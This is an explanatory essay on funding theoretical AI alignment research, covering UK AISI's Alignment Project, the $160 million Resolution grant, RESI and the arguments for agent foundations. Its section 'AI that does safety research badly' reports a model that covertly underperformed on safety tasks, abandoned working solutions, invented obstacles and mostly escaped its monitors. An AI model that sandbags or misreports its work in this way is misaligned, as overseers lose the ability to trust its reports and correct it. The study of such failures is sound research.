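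Most guarantees in learning theory assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. UK AISI wants an algorithm whose average regret per step still shrinks towards zero in a world with traps, which are mistakes the learner can't recover from, even if its assumptions about that world are wrong. The two-button example shows that this is impossible without extra information or some limit on the traps. A solution would matter for real AI, since an agent that controls a power station can't learn by trying every action once. Because Kosoy states the problem in terms of regret, an ordinary learning theorist could also check a proposed answer.

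### Who received the awards

When UK AISI announced its 60 awards, it did not separate theoretical projects from experimental ones. It described three projects as examples, and some of the winners' universities described others. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two projects, and the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) covers one.

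| Project | Lead researchers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economic theory |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Probably economic theory |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy | Mathematical theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi | Probably statistical theory |
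| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Theory, with large experiments |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit | Building an AI system |

Four of these six projects look mainly theoretical, and one combines theory with experiments. The sample is too small, and depends too much on which projects were publicised, to show the proportion of theoretical projects among all 60. But it shows that UK AISI was willing to fund theory well before anyone could use it.

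Bergemann and Morris, for example, study what happens when designers can decide what an AI remembers. Economists normally have to assume that people remember earlier dealings with each other. An examiner could question an AI, erase its memory of the conversation and question it again, and the AI would not know which earlier answers it had to match. A theory of when this leaves an AI with nothing to gain by lying might help people supervise AI, but developers would have to build real systems that do forget.

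Van Roy's subject is even closer to MIRI's concerns. He plans to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk. The main difference from an agent foundations proposal may be that the applicant is a Stanford professor with a long record in reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. Reviewers could see from that record that he was good at this kind of mathematics, whether or not they shared his worries about catastrophe.

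### Theory with referees and theory without

A funder can ask many academics about a proposal in learning theory, and they can judge whether a result is new, how hard it was to get and whether the proof works. UK AISI's advisers include the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who both praised the project's pursuit of "provable guarantees". In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had only one outside reviewer for MIRI's paper on self-reference.

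A theory can have referees and still not be useful. Academics were able to check MIRI's online-learning paper in 2016, but even a much more impressive theorem might have been irrelevant to safety. UK AISI had its own researchers help with relevance and outside experts judge the proposals, which seems better than relying on either group alone.

Researchers from an established field can also change the question to suit their methods. Economists are good at designing incentives, so they may treat alignment as a problem of incentives and leave out whatever doesn't fit. This would be a form of streetlighting. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad", but a very theoretical agenda can still avoid the hardest problems.

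Kosoy's example suggests that theorists can make it easier to find referees. By writing about regret and learnability, she lets people outside her small field check her work. Demski's question of when an agent should trust a successor is harder to state in the terms of an existing discipline. He could translate parts of it, but a proposal limited to those parts might leave out what he thinks is important.

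Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has also funded academic safety research. Projects in its 2025 programme received about $370,000 on average, and it also backed the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy referred people interested in estimating rare misbehaviour to a Schmidt Sciences call named SAFE-AI. A professor with a theory of neural networks could therefore apply to three large funders with broadly similar preferences, while a theorist of agency without a university post had far fewer options.

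### ete's review and the funders' replies

The forum user ete, who had kept a list of AI safety funders for several years, criticised these preferences in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* (2025). ete had helped projects raise about $2 million, some of it from the funders under review, and had friends who depended on those funders. ete openly acknowledged knowing little about some funders and had looked only briefly into Schmidt Sciences.

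ete praised Open Philanthropy's transparency and some of its grants to people changing careers, but called it "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness". In ete's view, it gave too much to academics whose methods could not possibly work on superintelligence, and who had never reasoned backwards from a good outcome to the research it would require. ete wanted it to recruit people who could judge conceptual work by its content instead of by the applicant's credentials, though ete thought very few such people existed. Open Philanthropy's own guide supports this criticism, since it admits that the staff may lack the expertise to judge such work.

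ete suspected Schmidt Sciences of a similar fault. It had promised to support approaches that new technology would not make obsolete, which ete liked, but it seemed to limit itself to academics with good credentials. ete thought few of them understood how different the problem becomes when nobody can safely test whether an AI would kill people if it could. The Survival and Flourishing Fund came off much better, although ete found its process awkward for individuals.

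ete wanted to love the Alignment Project but thought most of its priorities avoided the hard part of alignment. Some looked like "fun nerd things to explore", and others seemed likely to make AI more capable instead of safer. ete recommended a public database of grants and a focus area for agent foundations and "deconfusion", which means working out what the right questions are. The agenda does ask for agent foundations, so the complaint is only partly fair. But a few questions at the end of a long document on learning theory are unlikely to attract many theorists of agency, and a separate area might.

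An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied by arranging a call. ete reported that the call had seemed productive and that they both understood their disagreement better, and promised to write it up after speaking to another grantmaker. The call may have been more useful to them than a public argument, but other readers did not get to see Open Philanthropy's answer. Nobody from the Alignment Project replied in the discussion.

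A grantmaker at Longview, which advises large donors, agreed that there was little public evidence of its usefulness, and offered to share much more with people seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety and with their close advisers. ete replied that most of the information was probably harmless to publish and that more readers would catch more mistakes. Theorists have a particular interest in publication, because they can't correct a funder's misunderstanding of their work if they never learn that the funder considered it.

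Manifund gives budgets to people called regrantors, and ete thought it chose some of them for being well known. In its reply, Manifund defended its choices and asked ete to judge regrantors by their grants instead of by their "vibe". That is fair for most projects but much less helpful for theory, where it may take decades to tell whether a grant was good.

Manifund also invited ete to suggest better people. ete looked for people who understood the biggest problems and were not interested only in their own agendas, and gave eight names, including Wentworth, Eisenstat and Ramana Kumar, a co-author of MIRI's paper on self-reference. Giving them budgets would help unknown theorists more than asking Open Philanthropy's existing staff to be braver, but people who already believe in theory would again be making the decisions about it.

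### When legible signals are worth using

Funders rely on credentials partly because they have very little time. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), UK AISI set the deadline for 10 September and scheduled first decisions for 17 September. Ten people working 40 hours that week could have spent half an hour on each of 800 applications. Spending 100 hours on each, as Dewey did on MIRI, would have taken about 40 people a full year.

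Funders outside AI safety have the same difficulty. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme funded only 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that the programme turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. A publication record shows that somebody with more time has read the applicant's earlier work, though it doesn't remove the evaluators' doubt.

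Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people propose research on agency and ten of the proposals are useful. If reviewers can't tell which ten, about 10% of what they fund will be useful. Suppose also that six of the useful proposals and 18 of the other 90 come from people with a strong academic record. If the reviewers fund only those 24, the useful share rises to 25%, but the other four useful proposals get no funding.

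This is a good reason for a funder to use credentials, but not for every funder to use the same ones. If Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI all turn down the same four people, a larger total budget will not help those people. ete's criticism is therefore most convincing when applied to the funders as a group, but less convincing as advice to any one of them, because ete also says that good judges are in "uncomfortably short supply" and have other valuable things to do.

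For moonshots, Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, during which people would write out their proposal in more depth and discuss it with advisers. This could reduce its dependence on credentials, because reviewers could judge a long document instead of 300 words and the applicant's reputation. Open Philanthropy did not make the same offer for research on agency, where its staff had just as much trouble telling good proposals from bad ones.

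## The $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that was barely a month old. The year before, Coefficient had set a high bar for funding alignment moonshots. Resolution plans to do alignment theory on a much larger scale than anyone has before, with AI systems doing much of the work. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the chief scientist of UK AISI, who launched it with his co-founders in June as Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving announced the new name in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, explaining that a friend's startup was already using the old one.

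### The grant and the published reasons for it

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Its founders initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million, and they got the grant six weeks after their first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is nearly eleven times the total that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

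Coefficient Giving publicly described the purpose of the grant in only part of a sentence, as "scaling rigorous alignment research". Open Philanthropy published nine reviews and a long account of its reasoning when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and Resolution's grant was 320 times as large. Coefficient Giving also gave general reasons for making bigger grants: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, organisations need time to hire, and it wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them. These reasons don't favour theory over experiments. They apply equally to Redwood Research, which is known for its experiments on AI control and for which Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million.

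Irving was probably much easier to assess than MIRI had been. He played an important early part in developing the method of using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. His team at UK AISI also ran the Alignment Project. This record is good evidence that he can lead a large research group, but weaker evidence that theory will make AI safer in time, which Dewey had doubted about MIRI's work.

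### Which of the research is theory

Resolution's founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Daniel Murfet, one of the Alignment Journal's senior editors, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on this theory. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working in several research areas whose directors will have a lot of freedom.

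In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Irving listed the first areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Learning theory and complexity theory are mostly mathematics. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI at tasks people struggle to check, combines proofs with experiments. So does research on personas, the more or less stable characters a model can adopt.

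Irving argues for theory partly because nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent machine. AI companies study the most capable models they have and hope the results will carry over. He is less confident that they will, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Researchers can try to reproduce a future problem in a small experiment, or describe the future system mathematically and work out what it would do. Irving says the companies do hardly any theory because decades of success have led them to trust experiments.

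His main example of a problem for theorists comes from research on debate between AI systems. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. Suppose one of the argument's 100 steps is false, and the judge has time to check only one step. An honest opponent who knows something is wrong, but not where, has a 1% chance of picking the false step.

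Experiments revealed this problem, but they can't easily show that new rules would solve it for debaters much smarter than people. A proof could show this, at least in a simplified model. Irving says no existing scalable oversight method has such a proof, even in a toy setting.

Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, meaning that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training is long enough and uses enough data. The amount of training and data required can be impractically large. In an invented example, a theorem limits the chance of unsafe behaviour to 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of training rounds. This limit is at or above 100% for the first million rounds, so it rules out nothing, and it takes a trillion rounds to reach 0.1%. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers similarly complained that MIRI studied what a reasoner does eventually.

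Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove them for real neural networks. This approach gives developers a way to use an imperfect theorem, which MIRI's early work rarely did. But developers' confidence will depend partly on judging, without proof, how much the remaining differences between actual training and the assumptions matter.

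### How proofs became cheap

The founders thought theory had become more promising because AI could now do mathematics. When they launched in June, their best example was the unit distance conjecture, which AI had recently helped disprove. Paul Erdős had guessed that as points are added to a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

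Much stronger examples appeared by the end of the year. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* about AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI had released that week. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has more than two quintillion terms, but a standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both companies also released versions that a computer can check.

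*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from January 2025, had already urged alignment theorists to prepare for AI that could do mathematics. Theorists who have already stated their problems precisely are best placed to benefit from it. Kosoy's question about learning in a world with traps is nearly ready to give to an AI today, while Demski's question of when an agent should trust its successor still needs a lot of work.

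Resolution is betting on large-scale theory combined with heavy spending on automation. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental research because a proof is either valid or not, and AI is better at tasks with a clear test of success. Theory can also help people choose among the huge number of experiments that AI could run. The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. Irving contrasts this approach with that of his team at UK AISI, which had bet on bringing new people into the field.

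Making proofs easier to write and check weakens two old objections to paying for theory. MIRI's leaders gave up on their theorists partly because the work was too slow, and it may now go faster. Theory also had too few referees, and computers can do some of their work. MIRI's online-learning paper would not have passed a proof-checking program until its authors closed the gap that a reviewer found in 2016. But passing would not have answered the adviser's more serious criticism, that the theorem assumed away the hardest part of the problem.

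Funders also have a new reason to wait. If a theorem that costs a year's salary today will cost a few hundred dollars in computing next year, they could pay for it then. Waiting makes sense for isolated theorems but less sense for a whole research programme, because people still have to decide which theorems they want, and funders who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait long.

### What would show the bet failing

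Resolution didn't say in its launch post or its grant announcement what result would show that it had failed. The grant's conditions don't specify one either, since the $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, not on any discovery. Resolution would count it as a success to find safer ways of training AI, and also to find solid evidence that alignment is harder than companies think, so it could fail only by finding nothing important. The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell", and evidence that alignment is harder could be very valuable if it persuaded governments or companies to slow down.

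Irving's account of success suggests that a fairer test is whether developers or governments act on Resolution's results. He hopes to show a company, in a proof or a small experiment, that one training algorithm works where another fails, so that the company can try the better one on its own systems. Resolution also notes in its launch post that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced models. If Resolution has published dozens of theorems by mid-2028 and no developer or government has acted on any of them, it will be in the same position as the groups it hoped to improve on, after spending far more money.

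The automation half of the bet could fail separately. Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its initial sum if it can show that AI is successfully exploring many research questions in parallel. If checking the AI's work takes its staff as long as doing it themselves, Resolution will have no good case for the larger sum.

### Missing definitions

A proof is only as useful as the definitions in it, and alignment researchers still lack good definitions of many things they care about. For example, they could call a debate safe if the judge never accepts an argument that an opponent can refute. A computer might then prove that some set of rules meets this definition, but dishonest debaters could still win with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

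The speedup depends on how much of the work is proving things. Suppose a research programme would take 30 years. If proofs account for 90% of that time and become instant, it will take three years. If they account for 40%, it will still take 18, which is too long for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the future. Agent foundations is probably closer to the second case, because Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda consists largely of questions that nobody knew how to state properly.

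The founders accept most of this. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They plan to gather people who have that judgment, give them many chances to use it, and collect data from which models might learn it. They also want to test theories in experiments, which would give them a second, different way to catch bad ideas.

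A better reply is that faster proofs also make definitions faster to develop. Theorists often need months to work out what follows from a definition, and may then discover that it allows something absurd. With AI doing the proofs, that could take an afternoon, and a theorist could try 50 definitions in the time that one used to take. Somebody still has to recognise the absurdity, but people are usually better at rejecting a bad definition than at finding a good one, so this division of labour seems promising.

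### AI that does safety research badly

Resolution also has to trust the AI systems it uses. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior.

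Theory has some protection here because a program can check every line of a proof and catch an AI's false steps, whereas a busy researcher might miss the flaws in a weak experiment. But the AI can still fail to look hard for a proof, or translate the researcher's question into a slightly different one that is easier to answer. Invented obstacles are a particular danger for Resolution because it counts obstacles as results. Its researchers should be much more suspicious of an AI's report that an approach doesn't work than of a proof that the approach can't work.

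OpenAI found that the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, it thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. A theorem about learning algorithms may raise fewer such doubts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the problem doesn't affect every capable model. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check each other's work, which should help if they don't share the same faults. Its founders admit they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems are not scheming against them.

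Resolution's need for the latest models also limits its independence. The founders think AI companies may keep their best systems to themselves for long periods, or share them only with organisations that have very good security. Resolution may therefore need favours from the companies it wants to be free to criticise.

### How much may reach agent foundations

The grant may not help most agent foundations researchers. Resolution's launch post listed agent foundations as one of three examples under game theory. Irving later named it as a separate area, along with philosophy, but neither list included a budget. The founders have mostly worked on scalable oversight and singular learning theory, and the final choice of areas will depend on which research directors they hire.

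They expect some of the deep ideas in agent foundations to work "more prosaically" on top of existing language models, in combination with methods such as debate. This might finally give the theory a practical use, but it would also favour the parts that fit language models. That could frustrate researchers who think the central problems have little to do with any particular kind of AI.

The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund research elsewhere. If that budget were only 2% of $108 million, it would be $2.16 million, more than the $1.67 million that SFF recommended for six theorists in and around agent foundations in 2025. Resolution has not promised them any of this money. It also does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that early-career researchers may have fewer opportunities as a result. The founders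 invite anyone with a promising area they have missed to get in touch, an invitation that Open Philanthropy did not extend to most theorists of agency in 2025.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a more ambitious idea of what theory could do. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

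RESI's founders base their argument on the history of cryptography, their own field. People used to design a cipher, wait for someone to break it, and patch it. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and then invented methods that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Many of those methods have survived decades of attacks using ever faster computers. Testing an AI system can find failures but can't rule out others. The founders want to do for AI what those researchers did for cryptography, so that developers could analyse a system's safety before releasing it.

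Goldwasser's early work with Silvio Micali shows what a good definition can achieve. In a version of their test, an eavesdropper chooses two messages, sees the encrypted form of one, and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no practical method of guessing does noticeably better than a coin toss. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, so if a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the eavesdropper can encrypt both messages and see which result matches. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to involve randomness, which is not obvious from the everyday idea of a secret code.

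Cryptography is a better precedent than the chess programs in MIRI's 2014 agenda, because a broken cipher does real harm and theory replaced much of the trial and error. But cryptographers write their algorithms themselves, while nobody writes out the reasoning of a trained neural network. Cryptographers' assumptions also concern problems such as factoring large numbers, which mathematicians have worked on for centuries, whereas an assumption about how a superintelligent machine behaves will have had no such test.

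RESI wants to address the first difference by designing safety into future systems from the start, possibly with new architectures. Companies would then have to build AI differently. RESI expects them to do so if its designs remain useful and make stricter safety requirements easier to meet, but those requirements would have to be in place before superintelligence is built. When asked whether its approach is fast enough, the institute replies that "it has to be". It also says that definitions and impossibility results could be useful before the full approach is ready. It plans to use AI at every stage, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs.

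RESI takes donations from the public. Its page on a donation website, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, names the Edward Charles Foundation as the institute's host and lists two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet. Such a page would not normally show a large foundation grant, so it is a poor guide to the institute's budget. RESI and Resolution are also connected through the Alignment Project, which Irving's team ran and whose advisory board Goldwasser joined, as Schmidt Sciences announced in 2025. Funders should bear this in mind if they treat the two organizations as independent endorsements of theory.

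### Credit for theorems that AI can prove

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer treats a difficult new theorem as strong evidence that its authors understood the subject. Theoretical computer scientists used to be able to make that inference, but STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI makes it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cared about it.

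As recently as its 2026 conference, STOC treated AI mainly as a help to authors. STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes an experiment that offered authors comments from a version of Google's Gemini so that they could correct mistakes before the deadline. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list reached 1,665 papers. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read.

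The committee made several experimental changes:

- Each person may be an author of at most five papers, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human.
- Authors must put their names on their papers and make them public when they submit them.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.
- An author must appear in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and why the result is interesting.

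The video matters most for how the field gives credit. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, though the committee says it will still mainly judge the paper. An author with a correct proof of a famous conjecture could therefore be rejected for failing to explain it. This is reasonable now that the explanation may be the authors' main contribution, though it would have seemed absurd when a proof took years of work.

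These rules have drawbacks. Reviewers who know who wrote a paper may favor famous authors, and a nervous speaker may explain a proof badly despite understanding it. The rules also test only whether people understand their theorems, so a clear talk about a useless result would pass. Alignment funders could still borrow the idea. They would learn more about an unknown theorist from a half-hour explanation than from a list of publications, which AI has made much easier to produce.

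Funders have begun to respond to the same change. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million in funding and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics already contained 719 manuscripts.

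The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is setting up with Coefficient Giving's help, will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman is a Fields medallist, so other mathematicians will read his institute's work even without peer review. Theorists without his reputation will find it harder to get attention as the number of correct proofs grows.

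## Arguments for and against paying for theory before it has a use

Resolution and RESI have given funders new reasons to hope for useful theorems, but donors to agent foundations still can't point to an AI system that the research has made safer. They rely on more general arguments, most of which predate both organisations.

### The record of basic science

Some of the most useful ideas in history came from people who wanted to understand something and had no application in mind. Agent foundations may be worth funding for the same reason, if it is research of this kind. Dewey made this case in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, although he doubted HRAD itself. He thought basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted, citing Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing. Theory can also help engineers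 directly, by giving them a language for stating guarantees and helping them design better tests. In his reply, Soares gave Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples.

Turing's work is the best precedent for MIRI's. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, to settle a question in logic. His work showed that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and programmers still rely on this result to know which tools they can't build. Shannon had more help from practice, because he worked for a telephone company. In 1948 he proved that every noisy line has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with as few errors as they like. Engineers could then measure how far their equipment fell short of that limit.

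Dewey and Soares listed successes without estimating the number of failures. Such a list can mislead because people remember Turing and forget the theorists whose work came to nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each developed a theory with no use in sight, and ten of the theories changed the world. Histories of science would mostly be about those ten, and basic research would look like an excellent bet, although each theorist had only a 1% chance of success.

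Governments can tolerate a low success rate because they fund thousands of basic researchers and care little which of them succeed or when. An alignment funder pays for a handful of theories and needs a particular kind of result before a deadline. The historical record of basic research is therefore a good reason to fund basic science as a whole but a weak reason to fund any single agenda.

Readers of Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026) argued about whether intelligence can have a simple theory. One thought it was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics without absurd simplifications. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, since a subject tends to look messy to anyone who doesn't yet understand it, but conceded that the search for a simple theory had not worked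 out in every field. Another commenter pointed out that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying to find one for intelligence, whereas a huge number of people had worked on improving deep learning.

Darwin's theory of evolution is a less encouraging example than it seems. It explains why animals have the traits they do, but a doctor can't use it to work out the right dose of a new drug. Someone might discover an equally simple and true theory of agency that helps developers very little in predicting what their next model will do.

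### Four ways HRAD might help

A funder can ask how a particular theory would reduce risk instead of arguing from history. Rice and Manheim (2022) found in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that researchers disagreed about this, often without noticing, and distinguished four answers. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for their paper.

The most modest argument for funding theory before it has a use is "incidental utility", meaning that theorists learn useful things along the way. For example, Wei Dai thought decision theory could help people foresee how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail. The incidental utility argument is easy to defend, but Rice and Manheim note that it doesn't help anyone choose between research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) and other research.

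"Deconfusion" means replacing muddled concepts with ones people can reason about, as mathematicians once did with infinity. MIRI compared building advanced AI without deconfusion to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The resulting theory doesn't have to be exact. Critics answer that experiments on machine learning also clear up confusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also objected that inexact theories don't survive many steps of reasoning. One step would be to get from a theory of rationality to an understanding of machine learning, and another to get from there to a safe advanced AI. If a rough insight had an even chance of surviving each step, it would have a one in four chance of surviving both.

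"Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough that designers could use it to build at least one agent from scratch and understand how it reasons. "Prediction" requires a theory that people could use to work out roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network nobody understands. An engineer who knows how to build one safe bridge has something like precise specification, while prediction is more like being able to inspect any bridge.

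Precise specification helps only if AI companies adopt the safe design, and they have spent years and vast sums on a different one. Prediction would be much more useful to them but is much harder. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who claimed to be pursuing it, but Wentworth said he was. He compared his goal to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave without following every molecule. Both specification and prediction fail if good reasoning is inherently messy, as Christiano suspected, or if an exact theory exists but takes too much computing power to apply.

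Rice and Manheim conclude that HRAD deserves top priority only if safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed and at least one of the three stronger answers is right. Rice had published an earlier version of the analysis as a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), and a commenter there thought this condition was too strict. The commenter suggested asking what people would need to make advanced AI safe, beyond the research that mainstream AI researchers will have finished by the time they build it. On this view, HRAD could be the best thing to work on if it is likely to be part of what is missing, even if it could never align a machine by itself.

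That question is more useful to a funder because it directs money to work that others will leave undone. It is also very hard to answer, because nobody has a list of the missing pieces and a theorist can claim that almost any unsolved problem is one of them.

Another commenter on the post questioned whether a theory has to be exactly right to be useful. Economists know that people aren't perfectly rational, but they can still assume that they are because they have some idea of how wrong the assumption is. A theory of ideal agents could be useful in the same way if someone could measure how far a real model departs from the ideal. This seems to be the most promising way to put HRAD to practical use, but nobody knows how to make that measurement.

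### Covering assumptions that others ignore

Researchers don't know how future AI will work, so they may do better as a group if different teams start from different assumptions. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Safety researchers in industry tended to assume that future systems would resemble present ones. MIRI assumed less similarity and studied agents as unified wholes. Krakovna called MIRI's work somewhat controversial but "quite useful", because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

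Funding a theory that will probably fail can still improve the overall chance of success more than funding further experiments, if the theory might work where experiments would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that future AI will resemble present AI, and that experimental research will succeed only if it does. More money for experiments would leave the chance of success at 60%, while a theory with a 10% chance of working in the remaining cases would raise it to 64%.

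The portfolio argument applies to every neglected assumption, however, and there are many. Krakovna also wanted more research on AI made of separately trained parts and on less popular learning algorithms. To divide money among these options, a funder has to estimate how likely each assumption is, which the argument doesn't help with. MIRI's assumption also seems less likely now than it did in 2017. If a funder now thinks there is a 95% chance that the first very advanced systems will resemble today's neural networks, the same theory adds only half a percentage point.

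### Too little time

Theory that takes decades to mature can't help with AI that arrives in a few years. MIRI originally answered this objection in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which says that solutions to the problems it lists would make it easier to design safe systems "in ten years or in one hundred years". The solutions probably would help on either timescale, but that doesn't show that anyone will find them within ten years. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team ten years after publishing the 2014 agenda.

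Forecasts have become much shorter since then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

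The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not fully explain why the model had been wrong, so the exact dates deserve some caution. Several simpler methods, including straight extrapolations of recent trends, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

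In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, its technical advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. The forecasts above suggest that this condition is on course to be met. The most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, and transformative AI would have to arrive most of a decade later than forecast to miss the deadline. So the advisers' most pessimistic judgment applies to roughly the situation that funders now face. But they were judging an unfinished theory, and they could have been wrong about what it would contain.

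Funders who expect advanced AI soon don't automatically have reason to prefer experiments to theory. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would give theorists more time, and AI that can write proofs may help them get more done in it. But if these funders expect neither a pause nor such help from AI, they have little reason to start a 20-year research programme now.

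### What an extra million might buy

Theory may be less likely to help than experimental research but still be a better use of the next dollar, because so few people fund it. Suppose success in either would prevent the same amount of harm, and each doubling of a field's funding adds the same benefit. The benefit is then p × ln(S), where p is the chance that the research matters and S is its yearly funding in millions of dollars, so the next million adds about p/S.

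Suppose, using invented figures, that theory has a 10% chance of mattering and receives $2 million a year, while experimental research has a 60% chance and receives $100 million. Dividing each chance by its funding gives theory a score of 0.05 per extra million dollars and experiments a score of 0.006, so theory scores about eight times higher. But if theory also has only a one in ten chance of maturing in time, its score falls to 0.005, slightly below that of experiments.

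| Theory funding | Chance theory matures in time | Experimental funding | Theory's score | Experiments' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2M | 100% | $100M | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| $2M | 10% | $100M | 0.005 | 0.006 |
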